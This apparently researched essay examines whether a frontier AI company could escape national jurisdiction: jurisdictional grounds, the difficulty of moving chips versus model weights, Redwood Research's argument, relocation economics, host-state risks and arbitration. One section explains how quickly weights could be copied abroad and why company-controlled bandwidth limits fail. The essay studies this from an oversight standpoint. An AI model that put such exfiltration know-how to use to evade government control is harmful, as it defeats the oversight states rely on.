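# Whether a company developing superintelligence could become independent of national jurisdiction, and how states could respond

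## What national jurisdiction is and what independence from it would mean

Suppose a company has built an AI system more capable than any other, and its government wants control of the system. The company refuses, or starts moving its staff, money and computers abroad. Whether it can escape the government's reach, and what that government and others can do about it, depends on jurisdiction, which is a state's legal power to make rules for someone, judge them and enforce the result.

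Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown such a system. The companies most likely to build one are frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten frontier companies in the United States and estimated that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

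When such a company trains a model, it produces a file of model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. The chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them are together called compute. Weights are much easier to move across a border than compute, because an employee can copy a file to another country over a network, while a data centre stays where it was built. Whoever receives the file still needs a data centre to run the model.

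A company's home state is the country where, before any move, it is legally registered and has most of its staff and computers. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the United States. A host state is a country that receives all or part of a company from elsewhere.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three parts, and Ryngaert (2019) points out in *Jurisdiction* that these usually come one after another. A state first makes a rule (prescriptive jurisdiction), such as a requirement that AI developers report dangerous capabilities. Its courts then decide whether someone broke the rule (adjudicative jurisdiction), and its officials make that person comply (enforcement jurisdiction), for example when police seize servers from a data centre.

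International law is much stricter about enforcement abroad than about the other two kinds of jurisdiction. The leading case is still *Lotus*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. Turkey had put a French officer on trial after a French and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas and Turkish nationals died. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him, but the Court, by its president's casting vote, sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but has wide discretion to apply its laws, and the jurisdiction of its courts, to people and events abroad.

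How much freedom the judgment gives states is disputed. Read literally, it lets a state legislate for anyone anywhere unless a specific rule forbids it. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, an entry in a standard encyclopedia of international law, objects that states do not accept so much freedom in practice, and that a state needs a sufficient connection to whatever it wants to regulate. In Ryngaert's more political account, governments stretch their laws when they feel threatened, and other governments either protest or let it pass. A protest can make the claim of jurisdiction unlawful if it is intense enough and rests on legal grounds. What a state may demand of an AI company abroad therefore depends partly on what other governments will tolerate.

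### The grounds on which states claim a company

Scholars at Harvard Law School listed the accepted grounds for jurisdiction in 1935, and lawyers still use versions of that list. Four grounds matter most for an AI company.

Territory is the strongest basis for jurisdiction. A state has a claim over a company that has an office, engineer or data centre within its borders. States also control access to their markets, which lets them influence what companies do abroad. When the EU brought foreign airlines into its carbon trading scheme, US airlines challenged it, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 2011. The scheme formally covered only aircraft that landed at or left from EU airports, but on Ryngaert's reading the main justification was the failure of international efforts to cut aviation emissions. A government could similarly set terms for selling AI services to its citizens.

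A state may also make rules for its nationals wherever they are, and Kamminga counts companies as nationals. A company registered in Delaware is still American even if it rents all its computers in Norway. It could register elsewhere, but the United States could still make rules for its American founders and engineers.

States also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad because of its effects at home. In 1945 a US court, in a case against the Aluminum Company of America, said that a state may impose liability for such conduct even on outsiders. Germany, France and the EU have since relied on the same idea in competition cases, including cases involving Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. States disagree on the exact content of the principle, but it would seem to apply clearly to an AI system that ran in one country and broke into hospital computers in another.

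Finally, a state may act against conduct abroad that threatens its essential interests, such as a planned coup, terrorism or the forging of its currency. Nobody contests this protective principle, according to Kamminga, but the conditions for using it are ill-defined. A government that saw a foreign superintelligence as a danger to national security would surely invoke it, and other governments would have plenty of room to disagree. (States also claim jurisdiction over some crimes against their nationals abroad, and over a short list of crimes such as genocide and torture wherever they happen. Building an AI system is not on that list.)

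Google's plans in Finland show how such claims can overlap. In September 2026 the company announced that it would invest €13 billion there over two years (IBTimes UK, *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms*, 2026). Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that on 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and said that his administration would not let a project in Finland proceed. The American claim rests on Google's nationality. It is weak so far, because Trump cited no statute and the US Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Finland's claim rests on territory. Its Supervisory Agency had already told Google's project company to suspend work at two sites after more than 300 hectares of forest were cleared without the required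 environmental assessment, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026). The EU also applies its competition law to Google because of effects in Europe. None of these claims cancels the others. Kamminga gives the example of a merger that one state approves and another refuses.

To enforce a rule, a government normally needs a person, an asset or a machine within reach. Finland can stop the bulldozers. The United States has no lawful way to stop them itself, but it can reach Google's headquarters, bank accounts and executives. If Congress ever passed such a tax, the government would collect it in America.

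A state can often influence a company through its power over one person. Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns* reports that Trump said in a CBS interview that his officials had once told an AI executive to kiss his wife goodnight because he was going to jail in the morning, and that the executive then "totally changed everything". The story is Trump's own and he named nobody, so it is poor evidence about what happened, but it is a fair illustration of how a state can apply this pressure. Even if a company keeps its model weights on servers in several countries, the people who control them have to live somewhere and are subject to the law there.

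Once those people are abroad, the home state needs the consent of the state they are in to act against them there. Kamminga calls acting without it "absolutely unlawful", but states sometimes do it anyway. Israeli agents abducted the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu from Italy in 1986, and American agents abducted a Mexican doctor, Humberto Alvarez-Machain, from Mexico in 1990. Israeli and US courts refused to treat the abductions as a bar to trial, and US courts still follow that doctrine. A border therefore gives real but incomplete protection to an engineer who leaves with the secrets of a strategic technology.

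### Three kinds of independence

"Independent of national jurisdiction" can mean quite different things, and a company might achieve one of them without the others:

- Legal independence: no state's law applies to the company.
- Bargaining independence: the law applies, but the company can play states against each other and so get the terms it wants.
- Practical independence: the law applies, but no state can enforce it.

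Suppose a government orders a company to hand over its model weights. A legally independent company could reply that no state had the right to give the order. A company with bargaining independence would have to concede that the order was lawful, but might get the government to soften it by threatening to build its next data centre elsewhere. If the company had practical independence, the order would be lawful and the government would intend to enforce it, but nobody would be able to.

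Legal independence looks close to impossible under present law. The *Lotus* collision happened outside every state's territory, yet two states had a claim to jurisdiction. A company that left all territory could still be subject to jurisdiction based on its nationality or the effects of its conduct. More fundamentally, a company can own chips and sign contracts only because some state's law recognises it as a legal person. Ryngaert points out, however, that territory became the dominant basis of jurisdiction only in the sixteenth century, that law earlier followed the person or the community, and that merchant guilds and the Church kept their own systems well into the modern age. He thinks it is not unreasonable to expect private regulatory systems to rival the state again this century. That may happen, but states would first have to cede authority, and they seem unlikely to start with a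 powerful AI system.

Bargaining independence is a matter of degree, and ordinary companies already have some. Tesla and SpaceX have moved their registration to Texas, and Dropbox is moving its own to Nevada. Such moves matter to Delaware because it draws about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes, as Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* explains. But because these moves are within one country, they change only which state's company law applies, and the companies remain subject to the same federal law.

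The strength of a company's threat to leave a country depends on its outside option, meaning the best result it could get by leaving. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay from an AI safety research group, argues that this option is weak because the president could block a departure with powers he already has. AI companies have threatened to relocate in response to regulation before, and on this view they will no longer be able to use that threat. Anton Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, agrees that a wholesale move is implausible, and argues that because Washington knows this, a foreign invitation adds nothing to the company's leverage. He is more hopeful about a partial move, in which American developers would place a sizeable minority of their compute and business in allied democracies. He argues that this would give the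 companies a hedge and the allies some influence of their own.

The two disagree on whether a government would tolerate the gradual version. Redwood Research expects a substantial backlash even to a slow shift of staff and data centres, while Leicht thinks allies could present it to Washington as investment in American firms. Trump's threat over the Finnish project, though made at a news conference and not a policy, favours Redwood's view, since Google was only expanding abroad, not leaving.

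Practical independence would worry governments most, but a company would not gain it by moving its machines to another country, because the police there could reach them. The company may gain the new host's protection against its old home state, which can be valuable. In 1982 the United States banned non-American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. Other governments protested, and some passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with another state's measures. Kamminga records that the United States eventually suspended enforcement. The foreign firms escaped American law in practice because other governments opposed it, and they remained subject to those governments. To be out of reach of every state, a company would need either a place where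 no state can act or the means to resist any state that tries to act against it.

### How the question arose

The idea that an AI developer might change countries is older than the present disputes. In the early 2020s, contributors to online forums about the long-term effects of AI asked whether important development might happen outside the United States and China. One thought this was most likely to happen if an already strong company left to avoid regulation or nationalisation. The company might first obtain another state's legal promise not to expropriate it, then move its hardware there. The same contributor thought, with little confidence, that large American companies could leave but large Chinese ones could not. Others suggested that a company might spread itself over several continents, or release only narrow products that seemed too uninteresting to nationalise while it built up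 its real abilities in private. The sceptical reply was that states can seize property on their own territory, so a company would have to move before its government understood what the company had.

By 2026 governments were paying attention. The US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits to government use of its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September under one of the two statutes involved. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. In response, The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* argued that AI firms should move abroad. Some Europeans had been talking since the winter about bringing Anthropic to Europe. China had intervened over the sale to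 Meta of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

States have several powers to use against a company that refuses or leaves. They are not equally easy to use: Redwood Research judges that a US president could stop a frontier company from leaving far more readily than he could nationalise it, because the former needs no new vote in Congress. In outline, the powers are these:

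- Export controls forbid anyone to send listed goods or technology, such as advanced chips, to certain places or persons without a licence.
- Controls on people, company sales and money let a state stop an employee at the border, veto a takeover or freeze a payment.
- Compulsion means ordering a company to supply its systems or disclose information, and at the extreme taking the company over.
- Licensing makes official permission a condition of building or selling a system; the United States had no such regime for frontier AI in October 2026, a gap that Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* wants Congress to fill.
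- Agreements with other states commit possible hosts to apply similar rules or to help enforce the home state's.

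## What a company would have to move in order to leave

How well these powers work depends on what a company would have to take with it. Registering in a new country is mostly paperwork. To keep building frontier models there, the company would also need chips, electricity, staff, model weights, know-how, money and customers. Moving these can take anywhere from an hour to years, depending on which one it is.

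### Chips and electricity

Chips are the hardest part to move. The estimates below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which counts chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owns the chips |
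|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The largest AI data centre in November 2026, at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Anthropic uses the New Carlisle site, but Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner. OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, belongs to Oracle. Of the three largest sites, only Colossus 2 in Tennessee belongs to the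 AI developer that uses it, SpaceXAI.

If Anthropic wanted to take its chips abroad, it would therefore have to persuade Amazon to ship them, and Amazon has a large American business to protect. Anthropic would more likely leave them behind and look for others, but few are available abroad. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. If the world total is 17.1 million H100-equivalents, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports, the rest of the world has roughly 3 million, and OpenAI alone would need more than half of them. (This is a rough estimate because the two counts cover slightly different periods.) A rich company could try to outbid the present users, since Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute does not go to the top developers. But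 five American companies owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so American companies probably own some of the chips abroad too.

A company can't take its electricity with it, so the host state has to supply it. A big economy can manage one large site, but OpenAI's use tripled every year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and a host would have to keep up with such growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* considers a demand of 30 gigawatts, which would take around 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom.

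Nobody could move or replace all this unnoticed. Epoch AI finds data centres from satellite images and building permits, and a government can do the same with better satellites. A company that left its compute behind would also lose its current income and the means to train its next model. OpenAI, for example, used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and the other half for research and training.

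### Staff, weights and know-how

People move faster. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million over twelve months, which suggests a staff of somewhat more than 5,000. A few dozen of them could fly out over a weekend without attracting much attention, but thousands would need visas, homes and schools, and the press would report the move long before they had all left.

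Individual researchers often leave. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour complain that several employees of American AI companies have gone to work in China, that the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up a new company in Israel, and that Yann LeCun left Meta to start one in France. They write for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The US government has mostly let such people go. But according to an Anthropic statement quoted by CounterPunch, the government's June 2026 order on two Anthropic models also covered the company's own foreign employees, so a foreign engineer can lose access to the work without moving.

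When a company copies its model weights abroad, the home state still has the original within its reach, but it is no longer the only state with a copy. The people most likely to notice are the company's own security staff, who see the outgoing traffic but work for the company. The government might find out much later. Redwood Research thinks that a very capable model would look suspicious if it appeared somewhere without a large training run, which is true, but this would only raise suspicion after the copy was already abroad.

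If the company left the weights behind, it would have to train a new model from scratch. It would also, in a sense, lose much of its workforce. In September 2026, for example, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code.

Some of a company's know-how is in documents, which are as easy to copy as weights, and the rest is in people's heads. Redwood Research doubts that what individuals remember is enough to compete with the companies they left. What they remember is certainly enough to rebuild an old model. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. But some of that saving comes from better chips and published methods, and none of it helps much with a model that nobody has built before.

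### Money and customers

A company can move its money in seconds if a bank agrees to send it. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in June 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026), nearly all the money it had ever raised (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It therefore appears to have enough money to leave.

Anthropic's financial obligations would make it difficult to leave. It has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. The total is about $269 billion, twice its cash. By November its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, came to $900.9 billion. Leaving the country would not cancel these contracts, and creditors could sue in American courts for any assets it left behind. The lenders who finance its chips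 would also notice a departure very quickly. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic; the first such deal raised $35 billion.

A small number of people could start such a move, though. Anthropic's seven founders together hold one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide how to use it. They would probably still need the board's approval, and an independent body elects a majority of the board, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains.

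A company would not have to move its customers, because it can sell a model over the internet from anywhere. But 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. If all three closed their marketplaces to Anthropic, about half its income would stop until those customers signed new contracts, and American customers might not be allowed to sign them. Anthropic's five largest customers also account for about a quarter of its revenue, so a government could put a large share of that revenue at risk by pressuring only a few customers.

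### An hour for the weights, years for the chips

A model with 5 trillion parameters (the numbers learned in training), each stored in one byte, would fill a 5-terabyte file, or 40 trillion bits. This size is an assumption, because companies rarely publish the size of their models. Copying the file over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second would take about 67 minutes. A link ten times faster would take under seven minutes.

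To replace a one-gigawatt data centre, the company would need 500,000 chips if each draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server. It would also need land, buildings, cooling and a grid connection. The largest sites go from empty land to operational in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Two years is more than 15,000 times as long as 67 minutes, and even that pace is for rich companies in a country that wants the site built. A site can also be operational before it is finished. New Carlisle is already running, but Epoch AI expects its completion only in 2028.

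The company's rivals would keep adding computing power while it moved. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the quarterly supply available to rivals would grow about sixfold in the two years after the company left.

A state should guard the weights before any dispute begins, because once a copy is abroad, no later order can bring it back. Chips need much less guarding, because a government that sees a company trying to replace them has months to talk to the suppliers, the landlords and the host country.

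A model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. A five-terabyte model fits into the memory of 27 chips that hold 192 gigabytes each, so a single rack abroad could run a copy or two. That is too little for a company that wants to serve millions of customers or train a successor, but it could be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, so the state can't rely on its control over chips alone.

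Second, ordinary security is designed to stop thieves, on the assumption that management wants to keep the weights in. One sensible precaution is to limit outgoing bandwidth. If all outgoing traffic had to pass through a 100-megabit-per-second link, copying the weights out would take more than four and a half days, and somebody might notice. But the company's managers control the link and can raise its capacity. To protect itself against them, a government would need someone outside the company to monitor outgoing traffic or hold a second key, and the legal power to require this.

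### Redwood Research's argument, and how well it holds

Redwood Research's case that American frontier companies can't leave has five premises:

1. To escape American control, a company must take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.
2. The president can already block exports of chips and freeze transactions with foreigners.
3. The company can't move these things in secret.
4. It can't stay competitive if it leaves its American assets behind.
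5. The government would want to stop it.

The first premise seems right, despite some critics' objection that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres in America. Such a move is possible and might give the company a company law it prefers, but the US government could still order the data centres' owners to switch off the machines.

On the second, critics said that export rules did not seem to cover model weights. Redwood Research relies on the president's emergency powers, which it thinks could also block a transfer of intellectual property. Events since then favour its view, because the June order to Anthropic was an export control directive about access to models. A better objection is that legal power does not stop someone from copying the weights, which takes an hour, and the government can imprison the people responsible afterwards only if they are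 still in the country.

The third premise is sound for chips. According to the essay, smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions. But the total smuggled is larger than this suggests. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, though the uncertainty is large, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly what xAI, now SpaceXAI, had at the time. So a frontier company's worth of chips can get past export controls, but it took many buyers several years, and they did not have to remove the chips from a well-known data center like xAI's in Tennessee.

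The critics' best point is against the fourth premise. They say the location of today's hardware will hardly matter in two years because so much new hardware is coming. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5 times a year, everything installed today will be only 16% of the stock by then, so American control of existing data centres gives only temporary leverage. Redwood Research answers that the government could also control new chips, by threatening chip makers with the loss of American equipment and software if they supplied the company. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the company would have no other supplier to turn to. I would put this argument first, but the essay puts more weight on where the chips are now.

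The fifth premise is a forecast about politics. Redwood Research compares a departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects the president to act at once, even if the company were moving to an allied country. Critics answer that the same government has let Nvidia sell chips to China, so commercial interests may win again. The essay replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to the United States and that the government can stop them later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. That seems right, and Trump's anger over Google's Finnish project supports it. However, Washington has tolerated small losses, and did not try to stop former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers from founding Mistral in France.

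A slow departure would be harder for the government to respond to. A company whose compute grew 2.5 times a year could leave every American chip in place, put all its new ones abroad, and have 60% of its compute outside the country after one year and 84% after two. No single step would look like an escape, so the government would have to decide how many data centres abroad were too many. The Biden administration set a limit by requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government has since withdrawn that rule.

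Companies do not seem to be moving abroad yet. The five largest data centres on Epoch AI's list, by planned size, are all in the United States. Of the eight partners that Mint names for Anthropic's large contracts, only Nscale, a British firm, is based elsewhere. Foreign subsidiaries would not help much, because the US government can order an American parent to give its subsidiary instructions. The company would have to restructure so that a foreign firm owned the American one, and the government would know about that transaction in advance.

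Redwood Research allows one exception, a company so far ahead of its rivals that it could abandon its American assets, rebuild, and still be in front. Its lead would have to be very long, because rebuilding a large site takes about two years, while the best closed models are about four months ahead of models that anyone can download, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One critic of relocation also pointed out a timing problem. If the company already has a system that could change the balance of power, soldiers can seize its servers before it moves, and if it does not have one yet, it has nothing special to bargain with. The exception therefore requires either a company that is far ahead and a government that has not noticed, or a system capable enough to shorten the rebuilding.

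### When leaving pays

A company should leave if

*p* × *A* − *C* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that the move succeeds, *A* is what the company would be worth abroad, *C* is the cost of moving and *S* is what it is worth if it stays and obeys the rules. The left-hand side is its outside option. The rule counts a failed attempt as worth nothing, which is too generous if the executives go to prison and too harsh if the government merely sends the company back to work.

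Reports before Anthropic's planned listing valued it at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The estimates here use the higher figure and generously assume that the company would be worth just as much abroad. They count only one cost of moving, the $269 billion Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies for capacity it could no longer use. With a 50% chance of success, the outside option is worth about $730 billion, so American rules would have to destroy almost two thirds of the company's value before leaving made financial sense. With a 90% chance, they would have to destroy about a quarter.

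The chance that a move would succeed therefore matters a great deal, and the home state has more influence over it than anyone else. The state can also reduce the company's value abroad by closing its own market to it, or make staying more attractive by loosening its rules, which is what a company hopes for when it threatens to leave.

OpenAI was considering such tactics even in its early days. Leahy and Alfour cite a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. That would have been a way to raise *A*. OpenAI stayed in the United States. Leahy and Alfour want to stop the company, but the magazine based its report on several interviews and on records from the time.

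In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would cease operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. He had threatened to leave a market, which is much easier than leaving a home country. In this case *p* is close to 1 and *C* is small, since the chips and most of the staff are elsewhere. Leaving a market makes financial sense only if complying with its rules costs more than the market brings in, and OpenAI evidently decided that it did not. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the accompanying code of practice. Time magazine reported that OpenAI had also lobbied for softer wording and that some of what it wanted appeared in the later text. The lobbying began before the threat, so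 it is hard to attribute those changes to the threat.

The California case was about leaving a state within the same country. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, which a non-profit controlled, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop it. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the opposition grew too strong. OpenAI denied having such plans. The data centres were no obstacle, because the big ones were in other states, but many of the researchers lived around San Francisco and might not have followed. Moving might not have helped either, since California could still have claimed some authority over charitable assets built up there. In October both attorneys general allowed a revised plan, with conditions on safety and on the non-profit's control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,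 said he had also obtained a commitment from OpenAI to stay in the state.

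## Where a company could go: other states, special zones, the sea and orbit

A company that left the United States would have to put its chips in another country, in a special zone inside one, at sea or in orbit. Other businesses have already tried the first three, and several companies launched or proposed data centres in orbit in 2025 and 2026.

### What other states offer

A company that moved to another state would be subject to that state's law and police, and its old government might still intervene, as Manus found after moving to Singapore. It would still need to import chips, since almost no possible host state makes them.

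Hosts can offer electricity, money and legal promises. In July 2026 The Economist argued that a state-backed attempt to catch up with America's frontier models would be doomed, but that most countries can build data centres. It suggested that a country provide data centres in exchange for an AI developer's promise of access to the same models that Americans get. It said subsidies were unnecessary because AI companies are desperate for compute and will pay for it.

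The main difficulty for host countries is getting data centres running quickly. A new data centre waits on average two years for a grid connection in the United States, three in Britain and India, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea. The Economist cites a Carnegie Endowment finding that a nine-month delay harms the economics of a data centre nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. Germany could therefore lose an American company to a country with spare power, even if the German government wanted to host it.

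The Gulf states have energy, capital and rulers who can approve a project quickly. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia agreed in May 2025 to ship 18,000 of its advanced chips to Saudi Arabia's state-owned Public Investment Fund, as a first step towards several hundred thousand chips and 500 megawatts within five years. That month, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

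These projects are small for a frontier company. By 2030 the Saudi plan would provide about a quarter of the power that OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025. Both projects also depend on American permission. The Saudi plan went ahead after the US government scrapped export rules that might have stopped it, and the government could bring such rules back.

An opinion piece in CounterPunch advised AI firms to look for governments that would pledge not to interfere with them, in return for infrastructure investment and a reasonable tax rate. Many governments would probably sign such a pledge, but it is less clear that they would keep it once the company had built its data centre.

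### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described this problem for mines and oil fields and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company invests, the host has to offer good terms, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has spent its money on a mine it can't move, the host can raise taxes, add conditions or take the mine. The company can still leave, but it would gain only what it could save by abandoning the site. This happened in Saudi Arabia, where four American companies owned the whole oil industry until 1973 and the government had bought them out by 1980.

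Unlike the oil in an oil field, the chips in a data centre lose value quickly. A host state that seized them would get one generation of hardware and lose access to all later ones, so it has a good reason not to seize them.

The prospect of further investment would no longer give the host a reason to keep its promise if the company had superintelligence on its servers. A government that seized the building could also take the model weights, which it might value more than any future investment. The host would then be most tempted to break its promise when the company most depended on it.

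### Arbitration, and Próspera's claim against Honduras

Investment treaties make promises of this kind more expensive to break. Two states sign a treaty in which each agrees to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them for anything it expropriates. An investor who thinks the host state has broken the treaty can take it to an international tribunal, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. Usually each side picks one arbitrator and a third presides. The tribunal can award money, and courts in every ICSID member state must enforce an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own. Collecting from a state that refuses to pay can still be hard, because its embassies and military property are normally immune from seizure.

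The dispute over Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is a test of how much protection this gives. Honduras amended its constitution in 2013 to allow zones with their own rules, known as ZEDEs. An American company set up Próspera in 2017, gave it a legal system based on common law, and planned to earn income by charging residents for governance and by developing land.

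Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's own statement of its case, describes several legal promises. The zone law was to stay in effect for at least ten years after any repeal. A treaty with Kuwait guaranteed Kuwaiti investors 50 years. Honduras had also promised American investors treatment as good as it gave anyone else, so the company claims the 50 years too. It says it raised over $166 million relying on these promises.

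In late 2021 Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress repealed the zone law. The company did not challenge the repeal in Honduran courts. It took the dispute to ICSID in December 2022 under the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*. Honduras then withdrew from ICSID, effective August 2024, but this did not stop the pending cases, according to La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi*. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court went further than Congress and declared the whole regime unconstitutional from the day it began.

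Honduras argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first, but the tribunal rejected this in February 2025. According to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc*, the tribunal found that Honduras had waived this requirement when it adopted the trade agreement, and that a challenge would have been futile anyway because the Supreme Court had already found the repeal constitutional. In March 2026 the tribunal also refused to rule on Honduras's other objections to its jurisdiction separately from the substance of the case because the two were too closely tied, according to Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026).

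The company has therefore won on procedure but has not been awarded any money. Its claim has shrunk from about $10.7 billion to $1.63 billion. At the end of October 2026, El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras* found that firms in the zones were still operating, without the legal regime that had attracted them. The newspaper quotes a Honduran constitutional lawyer, Juan Carlos Barrientos, who thinks Próspera has grounds to sue but will have to prove its loss, since nobody has taken its property.

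Honduras's new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID arbitration convention again on 6 March 2026 to attract investors. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that civil society and Indigenous organisations oppose the return because they think the system puts foreign capital above collective rights. The reversal suggests that a country loses investment when it breaks its promises, although Honduras took four years and an election to change course.

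An AI company could expect less from arbitration than Próspera can, because tribunals award compensation and take years to do it. Four years after Próspera filed its claim, there is no award. In that time, a company whose compute grew 2.5 times annually would have multiplied it by 39, so even full payment for a data centre seized at the start would not restore the company's position among its rivals. The prospect of paying compensation also deters a small state more than a rich one. A $1.63 billion award would cost Honduras roughly 4% of its annual output, but Saudi Arabia could pay it without much trouble.

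An investment treaty might not cover the company. The United States has no investment treaty with Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so an American company there would need an arbitration clause in its contract or a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host. If the company moved fully and became a national of the host, it would normally lose treaty protection, because these treaties protect foreigners.

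Treaties also have exceptions. Infobae's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en arbitraje internacional* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a tribunal dismissed a $460 million claim against Honduras by a Mexican firm, JLL Capital, because the dispute concerned financial services, which the treaty's investment chapter excluded. The trade agreement that Próspera relies on lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and a government that seized a superintelligence would very likely invoke that clause.

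### Special zones and data embassies

Próspera wrote its own rules under Honduran authority. A host state can go further and agree that another state's law governs a particular building. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data centre in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another, and dates the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg.

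Estonia runs much of its government online, so it keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg in case of an invasion or a large cyberattack. Luxembourg agreed not to enter the premises without Estonia's consent and not to search or seize anything there. Estonian law governs the data, and Luxembourg supplies the building, electricity and network connection. If Luxembourg broke the agreement, Estonia could protest but would have no police there to enforce it.

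An AI company couldn't copy this arrangement on its own, because Luxembourg made its promise to a state. The company would need a government to sponsor it, and would then have to obey that government.

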